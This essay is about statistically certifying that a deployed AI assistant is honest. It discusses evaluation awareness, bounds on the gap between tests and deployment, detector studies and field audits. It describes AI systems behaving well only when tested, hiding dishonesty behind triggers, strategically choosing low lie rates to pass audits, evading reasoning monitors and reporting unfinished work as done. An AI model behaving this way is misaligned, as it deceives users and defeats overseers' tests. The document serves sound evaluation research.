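One bit of evidence for safety doubles the odds that a system is safe rather than unsafe. If a procedure succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, a single trial in which it fails provides about 3.2 bits. A benchmark on which unsafe systems fail 0.1% of prompts and safe ones fail 0.05% needs roughly 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much. A procedure that succeeds equally often against both kinds of system provides no evidence about which kind is being tested.

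If a dishonest assistant recognises every staged question and answers it as an honest assistant would, q₁ equals q₀, the logarithm is zero, and 3,000 clean answers provide no evidence about which assistant the insurer has. Kaur describes a related case in which a model chooses one strategy once it infers that it is being tested. All its answers then depend on that choice, so together they cannot provide more evidence than the choice itself would. The encouraging sample sizes apply only when the tests can provoke the behaviour that matters in deployment.

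### Two systems with the same test record

Liu's *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions* generalises this problem to any situations that the tests never reach. Suppose an unsafe system fails in those situations and behaves exactly like a safe system everywhere else. The two systems then produce test records with the same probabilities, so even an auditor who makes no statistical mistakes cannot tell from a record which system produced it.

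For example, the testing body might use dummy customer accounts that have no claims history. One assistant is honest with everybody. Another is honest with customers who have no claims history, but discourages valid claims from those who do. Both pass all 3,000 questions. The second assistant can pass without recognising that the dummy accounts belong to testers, because it only has to respond to whether a customer has a claims history.

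Liu shows that if each test has probability ε of reaching the bad situations, the auditor needs a number of trials at least proportional to 1/ε to have a fixed chance of detecting the problem. For example, if one staged question in 100,000 reaches them, the rule of three implies that the testing body needs about 300,000 questions for a 95% chance of reaching them at least once. If the assistant is dishonest in only a tenth of those situations, the testing body needs about 3 million questions for the same chance of seeing a dishonest answer.

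*Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) gives a general check for this problem. Evidence settles a decision only if the same decision would be right for every system that could have produced it. If an honest assistant and a dishonest one could have the same record, the record does not settle whether to certify. Any statistic the issuer calculates from the record alone, such as a confidence interval or a reweighted average, will also be the same for both. To tell them apart, the issuer needs evidence that would differ between them.

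Taken literally, this standard is too strict for a certificate that claims only 95% confidence, because even with ordinary random sampling a bad system can pass by luck. But the issuer can still use the check to look for plausible rival systems that would pass no matter how many more questions of the same kind it asked, and then decide what further evidence would expose them.

A theorem in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) makes the assumptions behind such results explicit. It assumes that the evaluator observes behaviour only in a finite set of situations, that some candidate systems respond to cues correlated with testing, and that at least two candidates behave identically in the tested situations but differently elsewhere. Under these assumptions, passing the tests shows only that a system belongs to a class of systems that comply when tested. The third assumption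 is close to the conclusion, so there is little to dispute in the proof, but an issuer can dispute whether that assumption holds for a particular product.

### How far off an estimate can be

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, puts numbers on the possible error. Black-box evaluators see only a system's inputs and outputs. In this setting, an unsafe model behaves badly when a hidden trigger is present and exactly like a safe model when it is not. The trigger appears in a share ε of test inputs and a larger share d of real ones. If L is the difference in the rate of bad behaviour with and without the trigger, then any estimate from m random tests has an expected error of at least

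(d × L / 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

for either the safe model or the unsafe one.

Suppose the trigger appears in 5% of customers' questions but only one staged question in 100,000. The unsafe assistant is dishonest whenever the trigger appears, and the safe assistant is never dishonest. Their true rates of dishonesty with customers are 5% and 0%, but in a test of 3,000 staged questions, usually neither will give a dishonest answer. Both then get the same estimate, and if it is right for one, it is off by five percentage points for the other. The formula gives a minimum expected error of about 1.2 percentage points for at least one of them, 12 times the certificate's ceiling of 0.1%.

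Srivastava's second theorem proves that choosing each question based on earlier answers does not help a tester if the trigger is scattered randomly across all possible inputs, since every new question still has the same small chance of hitting it. But such a trigger is, on average, as rare in customers' questions as in testers' questions. At one question in 100,000, it would affect about one customer question a month. The theorem therefore does not show that a skilled tester must miss a common problem.

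Srivastava uses cryptography to make the trigger common in real use while hiding it from skilled testers. A trapdoor function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. For example, the insurer's website could use such a key to attach a code to every customer's message, and the assistant could be dishonest only when the code is valid. Every real conversation would then contain the trigger, but a tester without the key could not produce a valid code in any reasonable time.

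This result depends on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, and on what the tester can access. Srivastava notes that it fails if the tester can run the function forwards and so create matching messages and codes herself. In the insurance example, the testing body can get around it even more easily by sending its questions through the live website, which attaches valid codes to them and so triggers the dishonest behaviour.

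### How far these results reach

These results all concern the worst case. They show that a test record alone cannot exclude certain systems, but not how common those systems are. Srivastava says that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers, and Santos-Grueiro says that the theorem is not a universal impossibility result. Santos-Grueiro also describes training a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when a prompt openly signals an evaluation and to behave differently when the same intention is only implied. This shows that ordinary training methods can produce such a model, but not that they do so by accident.

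Lift inspectors also rely on a premise that goes beyond their test results, and they have excellent reasons to accept it. They know enough about steel to dismiss the possibility that a cable holds whenever an inspector is present and snaps when she leaves. The argument therefore doesn't imply that we should refuse to certify lifts, as a sceptic might object.

The objection is right that inference from a sample always needs a premise of this kind. But the evidence about language models counts against the premise an issuer would most like to use, that a model is as honest in ordinary use as it is in tests. Models often recognise tests and sometimes behave differently as a result, so the issuer cannot assume equal honesty the way an inspector can assume that steel behaves the same whether or not it is being tested.

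The most pessimistic results also hold only if tests almost never reach the bad situations, but real models recognise tests imperfectly. Suppose the assistant fails to recognise 20% of staged questions, as the UK AI Security Institute's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 would suggest. If it misleads customers in 5% of its answers and treats unrecognised tests like customers' questions, it will be dishonest on about 1% of all staged questions. That is about 30 dishonest answers in 3,000, so it would have almost no chance of a clean record. A clean record would therefore be excellent evidence that the assistant does not behave this way.

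That conclusion assumes that the unrecognised questions are as tempting to answer dishonestly as those from customers. If the assistant recognises every awkward question about a refused claim and fails to recognise only the questions about renewal dates, its answers to the 600 unrecognised questions are little evidence of its honesty about refused claims. The issuer no longer has to assume that the assistant never recognises a test, but it still needs this weaker assumption.

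### What could connect tests to real use

A bridge assumption is any premise, stated or hidden, that extends a conclusion from tested situations to untested ones. Liu accepts that tests without one are useful for finding faults and for estimating risk in the kinds of situation they sample. To use those tests to certify a model for deployment, an issuer needs a bridge assumption, and Liu names three main candidates.

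The first is to expand the tests to cover situations they used to miss. The testing body could use accounts with realistic claims histories and send its questions through the live web chat. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* similarly recommends making test environments resemble deployment. It also suggests limiting what models learn about evaluations in training and suppressing their awareness of tests. After any of these measures, the issuer still has to assume that the assistant has no other cue that would change its answers.

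Small cues could matter a great deal in principle. Santos-Grueiro proves that behaviour in tests and deployment can differ by at most √(2I), where I is the amount of information the context gives the model about which setting it is in. For this formula alone to guarantee a difference of no more than 0.1 percentage points, the context would have to provide less than a millionth of the information needed to identify the setting with certainty. The actual difference may be far smaller than this limit, because a model can detect a cue without changing its behaviour.

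Liu's second candidate is a structural restriction, which limits how the system's behaviour can vary outside the tests. The insurer could remove account details and session data before a message reaches the assistant, so it could not base its answers on them. This would rule out the assistant that treats customers with a claims history differently, unless it could infer that history from the customer's own words. The restriction would also make the assistant less useful to people who ask about their own claims.

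The third candidate is trusted evidence from outside the system's behaviour, such as measurements of its internal activations. Srivastava shows that a probe, a detector that reads a model's internal state, can overcome the problem of rare triggers if evaluators know how accurate it is and have samples from deployment. With a probe that is right 90% of the time whether or not the trigger is present, the paper's formula requires about 1.5 million deployment samples to estimate the risk to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. That is more than the 1.2 million questions the insurance assistant answers in a year. The formula gives a sufficient number of samples, not the minimum, so a sharper analysis might need far fewer. Evaluators would still have to establish the probe's accuracy on this assistant.

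Liu allows for bridge assumptions beyond those listed. An issuer could, for instance, assume that the assistant's rate of dishonesty with customers is at most 0.05 points higher than in tests. The calculation would then be easy, but the certificate would only be as credible as the issuer's reasons for choosing that figure.

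## Can a certificate state as an assumption that tests and real use are indistinguishable?

An issuer could justify a small allowance for the gap between tests and real use by assuming that the assistant can hardly tell them apart (the indistinguishability assumption). If the assistant cannot distinguish a staged question from a customer's, it cannot answer one honestly and the other dishonestly. A certificate can truthfully include this assumption if it labels it as one and states an upper limit on how well the assistant can tell tests from real use. Experiments can show that this limit is too low, but not that it is high enough.

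### From the assumption to a bound

The gap allowance, δ, is the largest difference a certificate allows between the rates of dishonest answers in tests and in real use. Under the assumption, the certificate can state that if no feature available to the model separates tests from comparable real use by more than δ, the real-use rate is at most the test rate plus δ.

A feature is anything that an interaction either has or lacks, such as a spelling mistake or a mention of a refused claim. If 20% of customers' messages contain a spelling mistake and 5% of staged messages do, the two differ by 15 percentage points on that feature. The largest such difference over all possible features is the total variation distance, which Srivastava defines as the largest gap between the probabilities of any one event under two distributions. It is 0 when the distributions are identical, and 1 when some feature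 is always present in one and never in the other.

Suppose for now that the assistant always answers the same input in the same way. Each input then either draws a dishonest answer or does not, so "draws a dishonest answer" is itself a feature. A share p of tests have it, and so do a share r of real interactions. Since no feature's shares differ by more than δ,

r ≤ p + δ

Real models vary their answers at random, but this does not affect the result. We can treat the random choice as part of the input. It is drawn the same way in tests and in real use, so it cannot help to tell them apart.

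An equivalent definition of the distance in Srivastava's paper shows why the bound has to add the whole of δ. When the distance is δ, we can pair tests with real interactions so that the two inputs differ in only a share δ of the pairs. The assistant treats identical inputs alike, so its two rates can differ only because of those pairs. In the worst case, it is dishonest in every real interaction among them and honest in every test.

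δ has to cover only the features the assistant can detect, because it cannot respond to any others. If the insurer's website stores a customer code but never passes it to the assistant, the code makes no difference, however reliably it marks real customers.

### Further premises

To be "comparable" as the conditional statement requires, the tests and real use must have the same mix of tasks. Suppose the assistant is dishonest in 0.2% of its answers about refused claims and in no other answers. If refused claims make up 10% of staged questions and 60% of customers' questions, its overall rate of dishonesty is 0.02% in tests and 0.12% with customers. The rate with customers exceeds the certificate's ceiling of 0.1%, even if staged questions about refused claims are indistinguishable from real ones. The issuer can reweight the test results to match customers' questions, or choose a δ large enough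 to cover the difference in mix.

Answers must also be scored the same way in tests and in real use, as Vishwarupe and colleagues require when auditors measure the evaluation differential. The bound applies only to what the assistant does, so it does not cover a grader who scores test answers more leniently.

The questions must also be new to the assistant. If the 3,000 staged questions leak into its training data, being on the leaked list distinguishes every test from almost every customer's message, and δ rises to nearly 1.

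Finally, δ must use the same unit as the claim, because small cues add up. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) studies a related problem, telling an intact AI deployment from a tampered one. It proves that N independent samples can separate the two by at most N times as much as one sample does. If each message in a chat separates tests from real use by 0.2 points, five independent messages could separate them by up to a full point. An assistant that remembers a customer's earlier chats has even more cues.

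### How much the assumption contributes

With 3,000 clean tests, the rule of three puts the rate of dishonest answers in tests below 0.1% at 95% confidence. If δ is one percentage point, the bound on the rate with customers is 1.1%. The assistant gives 100,000 answers a month, so that bound would allow 1,100 dishonest answers a month.

| Gap allowance (δ) | Ceiling after 3,000 clean tests | Ceiling after 30,000 clean tests |
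|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.05 points | 0.15% | 0.06% |
| 1 point | 1.1% | 1.01% |
| 10 points | 10.1% | 10.01% |

If the allowance δ is one point, running ten times as many tests lowers the ceiling by less than a tenth of a point, so the result depends almost entirely on the assumed δ. If δ is 0.1 points or more, no number of passed tests can support the certificate's claim of fewer than 1 dishonest answer in 1,000. If δ is 0.05 points, 6,000 tests without a dishonest answer would be enough.

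The 95% confidence applies only to the test rate. It covers the risk that an unlucky sample of questions missed a fault, but not the risk that the issuer chose too small a δ. A certificate that reports "1.1%, at 95% confidence" without mentioning the assumption would mislead readers about the larger of the two risks.

### What a discriminator can refute

A discriminator is a person or program that tries to tell tests from real use. Its verdict counts as a feature. If it labels 70% of tests and 40% of real interactions as tests, the rates differ by 30 percentage points, so δ must be at least 0.3. Allowing for sampling error, one such result refutes any certificate that assumes a smaller δ.

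δ may still be large when a discriminator fails to tell tests from real use. As the total variation distance between the two, δ is the most by which any discriminator can separate them, and a poor discriminator can fall far short of it. If the testing body's discriminator labels half of each kind as tests, the two may be alike, or the discriminator may be using the wrong cues.

The certified model may also detect cues that the discriminator misses, for instance because the two were trained differently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on synthetic documents about how evaluators design tests. The models then scored as safer on safety benchmarks without mentioning in their reasoning that they were being tested. A discriminator without the same training might detect nothing unusual in those benchmarks.

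Using the certified model as its own discriminator solves only part of the problem. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model whether an interaction is a test does not reveal whether it recognised the test while answering. The model may work out that it was a test only when asked. It may also respond to a cue that it does not associate with testing, such as a customer account with no claims history.

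An auditor with access to the model's activations can check more directly whether the model distinguishes tests from real use. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites work showing that linear probes, which read those activations, can distinguish test-like from deployment-like contexts. If a probe succeeds, the activations differ between the two contexts, whether or not the model mentions it. If a probe fails, a more complex one might still succeed, so this method also gives only a lower bound on δ.

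### OpenAI's detector figures

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which compared conventional tests of GPT-5.2 with its real ChatGPT conversations. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified each transcript as a test or real use. Another monitor looked for metagaming in GPT-5.2's reasoning.

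The researchers also included deployment simulations, in which they take a real past conversation up to one of the user's messages and have a model write a new reply. The rates below are from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

| Source of transcripts | Labelled as a test | Metagaming in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.12% | 0.076% |
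| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100.00% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100.00% | 29.06% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.51% | 16.91% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (question answering) | 98.89% | 0.84% |

Even for the conventional test that the detector recognised least often, the gap from real conversations is 98.89 − 5.38 = 93.51 percentage points, so δ must be above 0.93. If the insurer's staged questions were as easy to recognise, the upper bound on its assistant's dishonesty would be about 93.6%, which is too high to be useful to a customer.

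The AIME row shows why a small gap on one measure is weak evidence. For the same set of transcripts, the minimum δ is 1.3 points based on metagaming alone and 94.6 points based on the detector's labels, and both minimums are valid.

These tests differ from ordinary conversations in subject as well as style, so the comparison is harsher than an issuer would need. The detector relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions and requests for a file named solution.py. A fairer test of the assumption would compare coding tests with real coding requests, or the insurer's staged questions with customers' questions on the same subjects. The minimum δ might then be much smaller.

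A large δ also does not show that a model is dishonest with its users, only that it has the information it would need to treat them differently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes the evidence on whether models use this information as mixed. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that voiced awareness had little effect on the benchmark answers of open-weight reasoning models. Aranguri and Bloom found that it made one such model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more often in a safety test. When δ is close to 1, an issuer cannot use the bound, but the assistant may still be honest.

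The simulated conversations came much closer to real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that models do not seem able to tell the two apart. The detector's labels differ by only 0.26 points, with the simulated conversations looking slightly less like tests. But the samples contained about 300,000 real and 224,000 simulated transcripts. If these are independent, the difference is about four times its standard error and is unlikely to be chance. A δ of at least 0.26 points is too large for the insurer's claim, which needs less than 0.1.

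The true δ could be larger still, because the researchers asked the detector to separate real use from evaluations, not from simulations. A detector trained on labelled examples of real and simulated conversations might find other differences. The way the researchers built the simulations is the better reason to expect a small δ, since most of what the model reads was written by a real user. But the simulations still differ from real use in the software that runs the model and the tools it can use. These differences apparently made one forecast from a simulation about 21 times too low.

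### Simulated tools

An agent's work is harder to replay because it depends on files, websites and other software that change over time. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with Codex. They gave this simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

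A judge based on GPT-5.4 tested the simulations' realism. It saw the shared beginning of a task and two versions of the final turn, one real and one simulated, in random order, and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated version in 11.6% of pairings without the extra materials and in 49.5% with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A result of 49.5% is not enough to determine δ. A judge who sees a pair has at most twice as much separation to work with as one who sees a single run, so if the judge is right in a share a of pairings, δ is at least a − 0.5. The judge spotted the early simulator's runs 88.4% of the time, which puts δ at 0.38 or more. For the improved simulator, δ is at least 0.5 points. It could be as high as 1 point even if the judge were the best possible, and higher if a better judge exists.

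An even split can also hide differences that cancel out. Suppose half of the simulated runs contain tool responses that are too tidy, which the judge takes as a sign of simulation, and the other half contain an odd error message that real tools never produce, which the judge takes as a sign of real use. The judge would then pick the simulated run as the real one in 50% of pairings, yet a judge that had learned what both signs mean could be right every time, and δ would be 1. Such cancellation was possible in the experiment because GPT-5.4 produced the real runs and GPT-5.5 the simulated ones, so a judge's reaction to the newer model's style could offset its reaction to flaws in the tools.

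The researchers also tuned the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, strengthening the judge between improvements to the simulator. This is a sensible way to find and fix flaws, but the final score measures only success against that judge. The certified model differs from the judge and reads the tool responses as they arrive during the task.

### Voiced awareness and blind raters

An issuer without a good detector can compare how often a model mentions being tested in tests and in response to real users' prompts. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) did this for Beam, an open-weight model. A monitor based on another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, checked Beam's reasoning and answers in Reflection's safety tests, and its replies to prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations people had with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. Beam mentioned tests about as often in the safety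 tests as with the WildChat prompts, except in tests involving jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules).

Reflection attributes the jailbreak exception to Beam sometimes remarking that the user is attempting a jailbreak. This may be a useful habit, but it separates those tests from ordinary use, so it counts towards δ. For the other tests, the similar rates remove one possible objection to the assumption but do not give a value for δ. Reflection also cautions that a model may be aware of a test without saying so, so its silence is not evidence that it is unaware. The WildChat prompts are only a stand-in for those of Beam's own users, who may ask different questions.

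People can act as discriminators too. In a blind-rater check, raters label each conversation in a shuffled set as staged or real. If they label 60% of the insurer's staged questions and 45% of its customers' questions as staged, δ is at least 0.15. The testing body can then ask the raters what gave the staged questions away and rewrite those questions.

A check that finds no difference is far less useful for a claim as strict as the insurer's. If raters label about half of the test questions and half of the real ones as staged, measuring the gap to within 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence would take about 1.9 million judgements of each, but the assistant answers only 1.2 million questions a year. Raters may also miss patterns in wording or formatting that a language model detects easily.

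### When the model is unsure whether it is in a test

So far, the bound has treated the assistant's behaviour as fixed, but a strategic model might change its behaviour depending on how likely it thinks it is being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to study this. Its example is a coding assistant that may be misaligned, meaning that it prefers to write insecure code. The developer runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant only if all are clean. If released, the assistant performs 10,000 real tasks.

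If the misaligned assistant misbehaved at a fixed rate of 1%, 1,000 tests would almost certainly expose it. If we began with even odds that the assistant was misaligned, 1,000 clean tests would bring those odds below 1 in 20,000. But a strategic assistant that always recognises tests would pass them all and misbehave after release.

If the assistant cannot tell tests from real tasks, it has to choose a single rate of misbehaviour for both. A higher rate gets it more of what it wants after release but makes release less likely. If it gains nothing from writing secure code or from staying unreleased, its best rate is about 1 in 1,000. At that rate it has a 37% chance of passing and, if it passes, misbehaves about 10 times in 10,000 tasks. Testing therefore catches most such assistants and keeps the rate of misbehaviour low in the rest.

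By the same calculation, a strategically dishonest assistant facing 3,000 tests would do best to lie in about 1 answer in 3,000. If it passed, it would give about 400 dishonest answers a year, a rate of 0.033%, which is within the certificate's ceiling.

This restraint can disappear if some real chats are recognisable as real. Suppose 1% of customers' chats contain a payment confirmation that no test could include. If this cue is common enough to be worth waiting for, a dishonest assistant's best policy may be to lie only when it sees one. It would then pass every test, whether there were 3,000 or 300,000, and lie in 1% of its answers to customers, or 12,000 a year. Its test rate would be 0 and its real-use rate would equal δ, which is the worst case the bound allows. A strategic model could therefore have a reason to seek out that worst case, which other models would reach only by coincidence.

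Cues that give tests away have a different effect. If many tests are recognisable but real use rarely is, an assistant that sees no cue has reason to think it is dealing with a real customer, and may risk an untruthful answer. Some tests also lack a cue, so the testing body can catch it. An issuer should therefore look for features that appear only in real use at least as carefully as for signs of a test.

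Kovařík and colleagues warn against reading too much into such simple models. In one extension, the assistant can misbehave in a way that the evaluator cannot recognise, and more tests do not discourage this. The assistant in these models also cares only about what happens after release, which does not fit well with the o3 checkpoints that acted on their beliefs about the grader. The argument gives issuers a reason to make tests realistic, but it does not replace a measured δ.

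### Is an unverifiable premise worth stating?

A critic could say that the assumption leaves the certificate empty. The customer wants to know whether the assistant will be honest with her, and the issuer replies that it will be if it cannot tell her from a tester, a condition nobody can verify. The issuer also chooses δ and could pick a value that gives the result the insurer wants.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the danger with a simulation of two systems, one of which behaves well only when a certain cue is present. The cue was always present in tests but sometimes absent in deployment. Across 100,000 simulated episodes in each setting, the systems failed 0.009% and 0.008% of tests. In deployment, the cue-dependent system failed 48.4% of the time and the other 0.024%. An issuer who had assumed a δ of one percentage point for the cue-dependent system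 would have been wrong by more than 47 points.

The argument for stating the assumption is that any certificate based on tests needs one linking test results to real use, and critics can challenge it only if the issuer states it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) gives an example. Its safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, includes the explicit claim that the system's behaviour will stay similar during deployment. To support this claim, the developer keeps training the system on the situations it meets there. According to the paper, continued training is not enough if even a few errors could cause great harm, and the developer would then need a guarantee that the system is not merely pretending to be aligned. A critic can therefore check whether the training is frequent enough and whether the use is really low-stakes.

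This defence works only if someone could realistically show that the stated δ is wrong. Suppose a detector labels about 5% of both staged and real questions as tests, as OpenAI's did for real conversations. Detecting a gap of one percentage point would take a few thousand questions of each kind, which an independent critic could manage if the insurer shared the data. Detecting a gap of 0.05 points would take about 1.5 million of each, so an allowance that small would be almost impossible to refute unless a critic happened to find a cue that never appears in tests.

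The assumption is therefore worth stating when δ is large enough for outsiders to test and the issuer reports which discriminators it tried and the results. The issuer should also give critics access to enough examples to try their own discriminators. For the insurance assistant, the assumption could support the statement that "if no feature available to the assistant separates our tests from customers' questions by more than one percentage point, at most 1.1% of its answers to customers are dishonest, at 95% confidence". It cannot support the claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000, which would need a δ below 0.1 percentage points. Even OpenAI's simulations, built from real conversations, showed a larger gap.

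The assumption also needs an expiry date, because the features that separate tests from real use change. OpenAI cautions that its production-like estimates for GPT-5.4 reflect one point in time, since both the traffic and the company's methods change. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category of misbehaviour they tracked, rates varied more within one model's period of use than between successive models, although changes to system prompts may explain some of this. The assumption should lapse earlier if the test questions leak, if the insurer changes what the assistant can see, or if any discriminator finds a gap larger than δ. A new model version should also end it, even if the tests and customers stay the same, because the new version may detect a difference that the old one did not.

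## Can samples of real use bound how often a deployed model is dishonest?

Samples of real use can bound how often a deployed model is dishonest if the auditor can draw interactions at random from deployment records and graders can recognise a dishonest answer when they read one. Such a field sample needs no allowance for a gap between behaviour in tests and in deployment, because it measures behaviour with customers directly. But it is available only after launch, covers only the traffic the auditor is allowed to read, and is nearly useless against very rare lies.

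### Why the order of events matters

Any cue that gives away a staged test is present when the assistant answers. For a field sample, the auditor picks conversations after they have ended, so the assistant can't be honest only in the ones she will pick.

The assistant in the earlier example passes every staged test but misleads customers in 5% of its answers. A random sample of 10,000 answers to customers will contain about 500 dishonest ones, whether or not the assistant can recognise tests. It may sometimes misclassify a customer as a tester and behave differently, but those errors are part of real use, and the sample will include them about as often as they occur.

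The draw has to be unpredictable. If the auditor always picked conversations whose reference number ended in 00, and the assistant could see the number, it could be honest only in those conversations. She should therefore use random numbers generated only after the period has closed. The records must also match what customers saw. An insurer could remove lies by editing its records before the draw, so it should send the testing body a cryptographic hash of each day's records. This is a short code that no longer matches the file if anyone alters it later.

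An assistant that knows about the audits may be more honest with everyone. This does not bias the result, because customers get the more honest answers too, but the rate of dishonesty may rise if the audits stop.

### From records to a ceiling

Suppose the insurance assistant has been in use for a year. At five questions per conversation, its 1.2 million answers make up 240,000 conversations. The testing body could then proceed as follows:

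1. The insurer lists every conversation that version 3 of the assistant had in the web chat during the year.
2. The testing body draws 10,000 of them at random.
3. Graders read each one alongside the documents the assistant retrieved, the tools it used and, where available, its written reasoning.
4. A second grader checks every suspected lie, and the testing body counts the conversations with at least one confirmed lie.
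5. The testing body computes an upper confidence bound from that count.
6. It raises the bound to allow for lies that the graders missed.

The rule of three covers only samples with no failures. When there are some, the testing body can use the exact binomial bound. If k of n conversations contain a confirmed lie, the ceiling u is the rate at which a sample would contain k or fewer only 5% of the time:

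Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) × uⁱ × (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i conversations from n. With k = 0, only the first term remains, leaving the equation behind the rule of three. If the graders confirm 12 cases in 10,000 conversations, the observed rate is 0.12% and the ceiling is about 0.19%. The ceiling is slightly conservative because drawing without replacement from 240,000 conversations makes the true uncertainty slightly smaller than the formula gives.

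Some published rates are calculated with a different formula, and an issuer should not mistake them for ceilings. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* uses Jeffreys smoothing, (k + ½)/(n + 1) for k cases in n samples, to avoid forecasts of exactly zero. For no cases in 10,000, this gives 0.005%, a reasonable estimate but only a sixth of the 95% ceiling of 0.03%.

### Lies that graders miss

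Grader sensitivity, s, is the share of dishonest conversations that graders catch. Graders will confirm cases at s times the true rate, so the testing body has to divide its ceiling on the confirmed rate by s to get a ceiling on the true rate.

To estimate the graders' sensitivity, s, the testing body can plant conversations containing known lies among the real ones. It should not tell the graders which conversations are planted or when to expect them, because graders who know they are being tested may read more carefully. If they catch 60 of 100 planted lies, the best estimate of s is 60%, but it could be as low as 51% at 95% confidence. Dividing 0.19% by 51% gives a ceiling of about 0.38%. Each of the two bounds has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the joint confidence is at least 90%. For 95% joint confidence, the testing body can compute each bound at 97.5%, which raises the ceiling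 to about 0.42%.

| Confirmed cases in 10,000 | Ceiling if graders miss nothing | Ceiling after 60 of 100 planted lies caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.06% |
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.09% |
| 2 | 0.06% | 0.12% |
| 12 | 0.19% | 0.38% |

With these graders, the sample supports a claim that fewer than 1 conversation in 1,000 contains a lie only if there is at most one confirmed case. Planting more lies is an easy way to lower the ceiling. If the graders caught 600 of 1,000 planted lies, the 12 confirmed cases would give a ceiling of 0.34% instead of 0.38%.

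The correction also assumes that the confirmed cases are real. When lies are rare, many of an automated monitor's flags are false alarms. AEI's *Reading the Mind of the Machine* (2025), an article from a US think tank, gives figures for the monitor OpenAI used to look for deception in GPT-5's reasoning. Its precision, the share of its flags that were correct, was 81%, and its recall (sensitivity) was 84%. The monitor flagged 2.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses, so these figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 0.4% of them. With the same false alarm rate on an assistant that lied in 0.1% of its answers, only about one flag in six would be correct. The issuer of a strict certificate therefore needs people to check the flags.

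A more serious problem is that planted lies may be easier to catch than the assistant's own. People who write lies for an audit tend to write ones that a careful reader can find, while the assistant might summarise a policy accurately but omit the one exception that would have helped the customer. If the graders catch 60% of the planted lies but only 20% of the assistant's own, the 12 confirmed cases are consistent with a rate of up to 0.97%. If they catch only 5% of the assistant's own, the upper limit rises to 3.9%.

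The testing body can reduce this problem by instructing the assistant to write planted lies that are hard to detect, and by reporting sensitivity separately for each type of lie. It can also have two panels grade the same conversations independently. If one panel finds eight lies, the other finds nine, and six appear on both lists, the estimated total is 8 × 9 / 6 = 12, one more than the 11 they found between them. If both panels overlook the same subtle lies, that estimate will be too low. The certificate still depends on the assumption that the assistant's own lies are no harder to catch than the planted ones. This is a bridge assumption, like the gap allowance, but it is about the graders' skill rather than the assistant's conduct.

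### Answers that graders cannot settle

Many statements cannot be checked against an agreed truth. Even on factual claims, people and automated graders often disagree. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), human reviewers agreed with an automated grader on about 75% of claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the reviewers did, so it is unclear whose verdicts an auditor should treat as correct.

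Graders should therefore be able to answer "undecided", and the certificate should report how often they did. To be safe, the issuer can count undecided cases as lies. If the graders confirm 12 cases and can't decide 50 others, this raises the ceiling, before any correction for sensitivity, from 0.19% to about 0.77%. A large share of undecided cases may also justify leaving a subject, such as predictions about future premiums, out of the certificate's scope.

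Honesty is sometimes easier to audit than truth, because the auditor can compare the answer with the assistant's own records. OpenAI defines deception as a response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. If an assistant claims to have searched a customer's file and the log contains no search, the auditor can tell that the claim is false without knowing what the file contained. The insurer can allow such comparisons by storing the documents the assistant retrieved for each answer. The auditor could then see from the stale physiotherapy document that the false "yes" was an honest mistake.

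When no log shows whether a model was dishonest, auditors often rely on its written reasoning, which is becoming less dependable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a substantial decrease in how much the model's reasoning reveals about misbehaviour. In one evaluation, telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning could make it write much less, which occasionally let it evade monitors that read only the reasoning. Astra can also complete many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could.

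Reading the reasoning alone is also not enough. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes cases that such a monitor missed in GPT-5.6 Sol. In its reasoning, the model often treated a broken tool as a temporary problem, or even planned to disclose it. The dishonesty appeared only in the final answer, which could present unverified work as finished. Graders should therefore see the reasoning, actions and answer together, and the testing body should remeasure the graders' sensitivity for every model version.

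Losing access to the model's reasoning may matter less for some kinds of dishonesty than for others. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5-series models reply to old public chats and compared their misalignment rates with those in production. The estimates were off by an average factor of 2.5 when graders could read the reasoning and 3.1 when they could not, but the difference was not statistically significant. An issuer that cannot read the reasoning could measure sensitivity without it and accept a higher ceiling.

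### Answers that resemble each other

Answers in the same conversation are not independent. An assistant that misleads a customer about a refused claim will probably repeat the falsehood when she asks a follow-up question. If the testing body draws 2,000 conversations and treats their 10,000 answers as independent trials, it will overstate its evidence.

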